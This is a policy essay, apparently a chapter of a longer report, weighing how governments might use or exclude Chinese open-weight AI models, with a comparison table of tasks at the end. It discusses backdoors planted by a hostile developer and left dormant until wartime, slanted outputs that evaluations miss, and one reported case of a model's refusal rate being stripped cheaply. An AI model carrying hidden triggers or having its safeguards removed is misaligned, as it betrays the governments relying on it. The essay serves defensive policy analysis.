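Using the Chinese model only as a fallback reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The ministry would normally rely on the American model, and on the Chinese one for perhaps a few weeks in a decade. But those weeks might come during a war or a diplomatic crisis, when a hostile state would most want a backdoor to work. Staff would also have less experience with the fallback's mistakes and less time to check its advice.

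The ministry could limit the fallback to tasks whose results people can easily check. Software can confirm that a delivery schedule sends each depot the right amount of fuel, so a Chinese model could draft the schedule with little danger. Analysts could go back to summarising intelligence reports themselves, even if that meant covering fewer reports.

A European open-weight model would be another choice of fallback if it did the work well enough. It might make more mistakes than the best Chinese model, but a fallback only has to do the ministry's essential work for a few weeks, which may be a much lower standard than matching the world's best model.

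## What governments allow, and the case for each policy

Governments can decide task by task whether to use a foreign model. A ministry might let a Chinese model draft delivery schedules, for example, but keep it away from intelligence reports. Governments can also exclude every model from a rival state, allow such models only on sealed domestic computers, or build and fund models they have better reason to trust. Most governments mix these policies, and defence ministries often have stricter rules than the rest of the government.

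### Excluding models from rival states

Section 1532 of the US defence act for 2026 bars the Pentagon from using or acquiring AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, including AI from DeepSeek and its parent company High Flyer, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. The ban also covers contractors, but the defence secretary can waive it case by case for purposes such as scientific research, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). A separate section orders the intelligence agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems, according to Legis1. The Pentagon's ban depends on who developed a model, so it still applies to DeepSeek on a sealed computer.

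Civilian agencies have had more freedom. SecurityWeek's *Bipartisan Bill Aims to Block Chinese AI From Federal Agencies* reports that the No Adversarial AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in June 2025, would block Chinese AI from all federal agencies, with exceptions for research and counterterrorism. In November 2026 two House committee chairmen were still calling for a ban on Chinese models in federal systems, which suggests that Congress had not yet imposed a general one. The rules may soon change again. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the 2027 defence bill.

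The best argument for exclusion is that nobody has to find a backdoor or estimate how likely one is. Exclusion also protects against harms the gate misses, such as slanted advice and flawed code, at least when they come from the excluded developer. A government that already has good models from home or close allies may give up very little.

### The House committees' report

The two chairmen set out their case on 20 November 2026 in the *Joint Investigation Report* of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Over seven months, their staff had requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. They also received classified briefings and held closed meetings with agencies, industry and academics. They examined whether American policy leaves companies to choose between expensive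 American models and cheap Chinese ones.

The investigators found that Airbnb's customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen handle about 80,000 customer exchanges a day, and that DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families on which it spent at least $5,000 each. Chinese models made up 41 per cent of the past year's downloads from the leading public collection of open models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The committees call the three companies illustrative. These commercial examples show how easily Chinese models spread, but not how often they are used in government work.

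The finding most relevant to the gate is that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". The evidence includes research like CrowdStrike's on politically sensitive prompts. This research justifies testing with unusual prompts, but it has not shown that anyone planted the flaws. Such differences also make it harder to evaluate Chinese models systematically, as the committees recommend, because evaluators would have to go well beyond the usual tests. Evaluations that miss hidden behaviour in Chinese models will probably miss it in American models too.

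Other evidence in the report concerns attackers. Someone reduced the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest model from about 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent for an estimated $4,400. The chairmen cite public reports that an attacker used a Chinese hacking tool, powered by a DeepSeek model, to break into South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026. These are good reasons to strengthen defences, but barring Chinese models from government offices would not stop criminals from using them.

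The report makes 12 recommendations. According to Bot Mutiny, the chairmen would bar Chinese models from federal agencies and their contractors' government work, with a few waivers, and from the riskiest functions in critical infrastructure. They also want an American programme to develop open-weight models, a standard for recording where a model came from, and an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product.

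The chairmen warn of another costly "rip and replace" programme like the one for Huawei equipment, but DoorDash's experience only partly supports that warning. One of its Chinese models is embedded in a larger system and could take up to six months to replace. The company said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

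### Whether anyone could enforce a ban

Some proposals would also stop private companies and citizens from using Chinese open-weight models. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers (2026) asks what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and what it would mean for digital sovereignty.

Enforcement is difficult because the weights are files that anyone with a copy can pass on. Those of GLM-5 would fit on one portable drive. But running a large model takes a lot of computing power, and most people get their models from a few websites. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that a ban on dangerous open-weight models could therefore apply to platforms such as Hugging Face and cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight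 Models*, likewise thinks that controls can work after release, but only at the right chokepoints. Such measures would probably stop most law-abiding companies, but they would do much less to stop an intelligence agency or a criminal with its own hardware.

An American ban might also face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026) writes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether the law protects model weights as speech.

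Bans also face economic objections. The Atlantic Council argues that a categorical ban could undermine American competition because startups and researchers regularly use open models. It says governments should regulate conduct instead of code. Brookings' *Why Open Weight Models Are Crucial for American AI Leadership* warns that bans invite retaliation and reduce the incentive to innovate. It compares bans to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it says raised prices.

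These objections are much weaker against a rule that covers only the government's own work. A ministry can tell its staff which software to use and write the same requirement into its contracts, while companies remain free to use Chinese models for other work. Such a rule might even encourage domestic developers by guaranteeing them a customer.

The harder problem for a government-only rule is finding out which models contractors use. Anysphere built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and the public learned this only when an outside developer identified the Moonshot model. A company can download a model's weights without a contract and may pay the developer nothing, so auditors can't rely on invoices. A bill of materials would help with honest suppliers, but the ministry would need technical tests, inspections and penalties for false declarations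 to deal with dishonest ones.

### China's limits on American models

China also limits its use of rival models, partly because American companies do not sell to it. Anthropic and OpenAI do not officially support users in mainland China, so many programmers there reach Claude and GPT through relay services, which pass requests to models abroad. In June 2026 the Ministry of State Security warned that some of these services have weak security and could leak or sell users' data (Jiang, 2026, *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*). The ministry advised developers to choose authorised platforms. It was worried about the intermediary as well as the American developer, and a government that buys foreign AI through a reseller should worry about both too.

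China faces fewer obstacles to using American open-weight models. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama into ChatBIT, a tool intended for military intelligence work. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the company had no way to enforce it. ChatBIT was a research project, so it does not show that Chinese forces relied on Llama in operations.

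More recent tenders suggest a shift towards domestic models. The House committees found a July 2026 tender for a military cyber training facility that required DeepSeek. Another military project called for models from four Chinese developers on a network cut off from the internet. Once domestic models were good enough, the Chinese military had little reason to accept the risks of an American one. The isolated network also suggests that sealing a system can be worthwhile even when a government trusts the model.

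### Allowing models on sealed domestic systems

The case for sealed systems is strongest where the main worry is that data will leak or that the supplier will withdraw access. IANS reported that even the House committees accept that user data is much less likely to go straight to China if the model runs on American servers. Microsoft (2026) argues that open weights let organisations control their data, adapt a model to their needs and avoid being locked into one provider. Microsoft has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells the cloud services on which many customers would run such models.

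The European Union uses sealed systems for research. ENISA and the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, are testing a couple of Chinese open-weight models, according to *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). The JRC runs the models on its own secure computers and has not asked the Chinese developers for special access. Its study compares the models with leading American and European systems and covers their abilities, shortcomings and risks.

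The Commission says it does not plan to use the Chinese models in its daily work. It is sensible to treat studying a model differently from using it, because researchers expect a model to fail, while officials who use it every day may come to rely on it. But the tests may not show whether the models are safe for government use. An official said safety and security are not the main focus of the JRC's work, and nobody has yet published the results.

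India announced a more ambitious version in January 2025, when its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said the country would host DeepSeek's models on domestic servers to address privacy concerns. Around the same time, the finance ministry told its staff not to use ChatGPT or DeepSeek on office devices because of the risk to confidential documents. The two decisions are consistent if the domestic servers were meant mainly for companies and researchers. Krutrim, an Indian company, soon offered DeepSeek's models on its own cloud. In April 2025 the government chose another Indian company, Sarvam, to build a large domestic model, so hosting DeepSeek was at most part of its plan.

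Domestic hosting would have kept Indian data in India, but it would not have removed the effects of political training from the model's weights. That matters more to India than to most countries because China claims the Indian state of Arunachal Pradesh. An Indian official who asked the model to summarise a border dispute could get a slanted answer even if the model ran on a server in Mumbai.

Sealed systems also leave a government dependent on China for later versions. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares Chinese companies' strategy of giving away the weights and selling the products around them to Huawei's strategy in telecoms. New licences already require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* describes open weights as a hedge against American limits on computing exports.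 Beijing's reason for releasing weights as a hedge could disappear if the limits were lifted or if China's own chips became good enough.

### Allowing models by task

A government can also decide task by task whether to allow a foreign model, based on how much an undetected failure would cost. Suppose the model would save a ministry $200,000 a year compared with the best model it trusts. If an undetected failure would cost at most $100,000, the ministry comes out ahead even if one happens every year. But if a failure would cost $50 million, it comes out ahead only if the foreign model adds less than 0.4 percentage points to the yearly chance of one. No existing test can show that the added risk from a hostile developer's model is that low.

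The ministry should compare the foreign model with the best trusted one, which may offer most of the same benefits. It can measure how often accidental failures happen, but the developer might leave a backdoor inactive for years and then trigger it during a war, when the damage would be greatest. For a model from a hostile state, the ministry should therefore give more weight to the worst plausible failure than to the average one.

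Some supporters of this approach prefer security standards to bans, a position that an article in War on the Rocks argued for in April 2026. American law already contains both. Section 1513 of the same defence act orders the Pentagon to write security standards for the AI it uses, and these will become conditions of the relevant contracts, according to Lawfare. A standard has the advantage of covering every supplier, including American ones whose models have ordinary flaws. It can require isolated computers, complete logs and proof of where the weights came from. But nobody can write a useful standard for something that can't be measured, so a model could meet every requirement and still contain a backdoor.

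Tasks are also hard to keep apart. A translator who has an approved tool for public documents may paste a confidential one into it when a deadline is close. Software can block confidential files, but only if someone has labeled them. Small tasks can also add up. One slightly slanted translation does little harm, but if the same model translates everything a ministry reads about a country for five years, its slant could affect how the ministry understands that country.

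### Building or funding trusted alternatives

If a government could get an equally good model from a developer it trusted, it would have little reason to accept the risks of a Chinese one. The House chairmen want an American open-weight programme for this reason. In the ranking the committees reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

A European ministry that insists on a European model must also accept a weaker one for now. Mistral presented its Large 4 model in October 2026 as the strongest open-weight system built outside China. In the same week, Politico reported that a large German technology company had dropped Mistral for Chinese open models. CFG's *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* warns that adopting Chinese open weights uncritically would only replace one dependency with another, but also acknowledges that Mistral does not compete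 at the frontier.

A weaker model is acceptable for many tasks, such as translating forms. It is a bigger problem in cyber defence, where the attackers may have better models. Public money can narrow the gap, but the developer has to train new versions repeatedly to keep up, so a single large grant would buy a good model for perhaps a year or two. Countries could share the cost, but each would then depend on its partners, who might disagree about military use as Anthropic and the Pentagon did.

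Trust also depends on which government is using the model. An American open-weight model would still be foreign to the Indian and French governments. Downloading it in time would protect them against another sudden suspension, but they would still have to take its training largely on faith. A domestic developer can also make the same mistakes as a foreign one. If the ministry stopped checking because it trusted the model, it could end up with more undetected errors than before.

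### Three tasks compared

The policies lead to different results for different kinds of work. The table shows what happens if the ministry has a trusted model that is good but somewhat weaker than the best Chinese one.

| Task | Exclude rivals' models | Allow them on sealed systems | Decide by cost of undetected failure | Fund a trusted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating public documents | Safe, but may mean worse translations | Low risk, though political slant remains | Allow, with spot checks | Useful, but hard to justify for this task alone |
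| Writing code for a weapons system | Removes one source of planted flaws | Little protection, because the code leaves the sealed system | Refuse | Worth paying for, with the same strict tests |
| Summarising intelligence for a minister | Removes the rival's slant, though others remain | Keeps secrets in, but does not prevent omissions | Refuse as the main source | Worth paying for, with analysts reading the originals |

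Translating public documents is the easiest use of a foreign model to justify, because the documents contain no secrets and other people can compare the translation with the original. A ministry might have a translator check one document in fifty and every passage it plans to quote. It should still prefer a sealed system to a hosted one, because a hosted system lets the supplier see which documents the ministry wants translated. If a defence ministry suddenly requests every public report on one foreign harbour, that can reveal what it is planning. Excluding the foreign model does more harm than good here unless the trusted model translates about as well. A person should check every line of documents with legal force, such as treaties, whichever model produced the draft.

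Code for a weapons system is close to the opposite case. Sealing the computer that runs the model does little good, because the code goes into a missile or a radar and may stay there for 20 years after the ministry has deleted the model. A planted flaw might be triggered only by a date or location that no test includes. The saving from faster programming is small compared with the harm if a weapon fails in a war, so excluding untrusted models is easy to defend. The ministry should spend part of what it saves on less sensitive work on stricter tests, since a trusted model can also write a disastrous bug.

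Even a weapons programme might have a use for the rival's model. The ministry could run it on a sealed computer to look for flaws in code that others had written. If the model missed a flaw, the ministry would be no worse off, provided that it did not reduce its other checks. If the model found one, a programmer could confirm the problem and write the repair by hand. The ministry should not install a repair that the model wrote, because that would be new code from the untrusted source. In the United States, the Pentagon would need a waiver even to search for flaws this way.

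Intelligence summaries are harder to check than code because nobody can run tests on them. A minister with ten minutes to read a one-page summary will rarely go back to the forty reports behind it. A sealed system stops the reports from being stolen, but it doesn't stop the model from leaving things out of the summary. One missing report could contribute to a lost battle, and people might never trace the loss to the summary. A government that decides task by task would therefore bar the model from this work, as it would under a policy of exclusion.

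A country with no trusted model faces a worse choice, between the risk that a model is withdrawn and the risk that one slants the summaries. It could avoid both risks by having its analysts write the summaries, though they would cover fewer reports, and using the foreign model only to suggest reports they had overlooked. The model could then add a report to the minister's page only after an analyst had read it, and it could not remove any.
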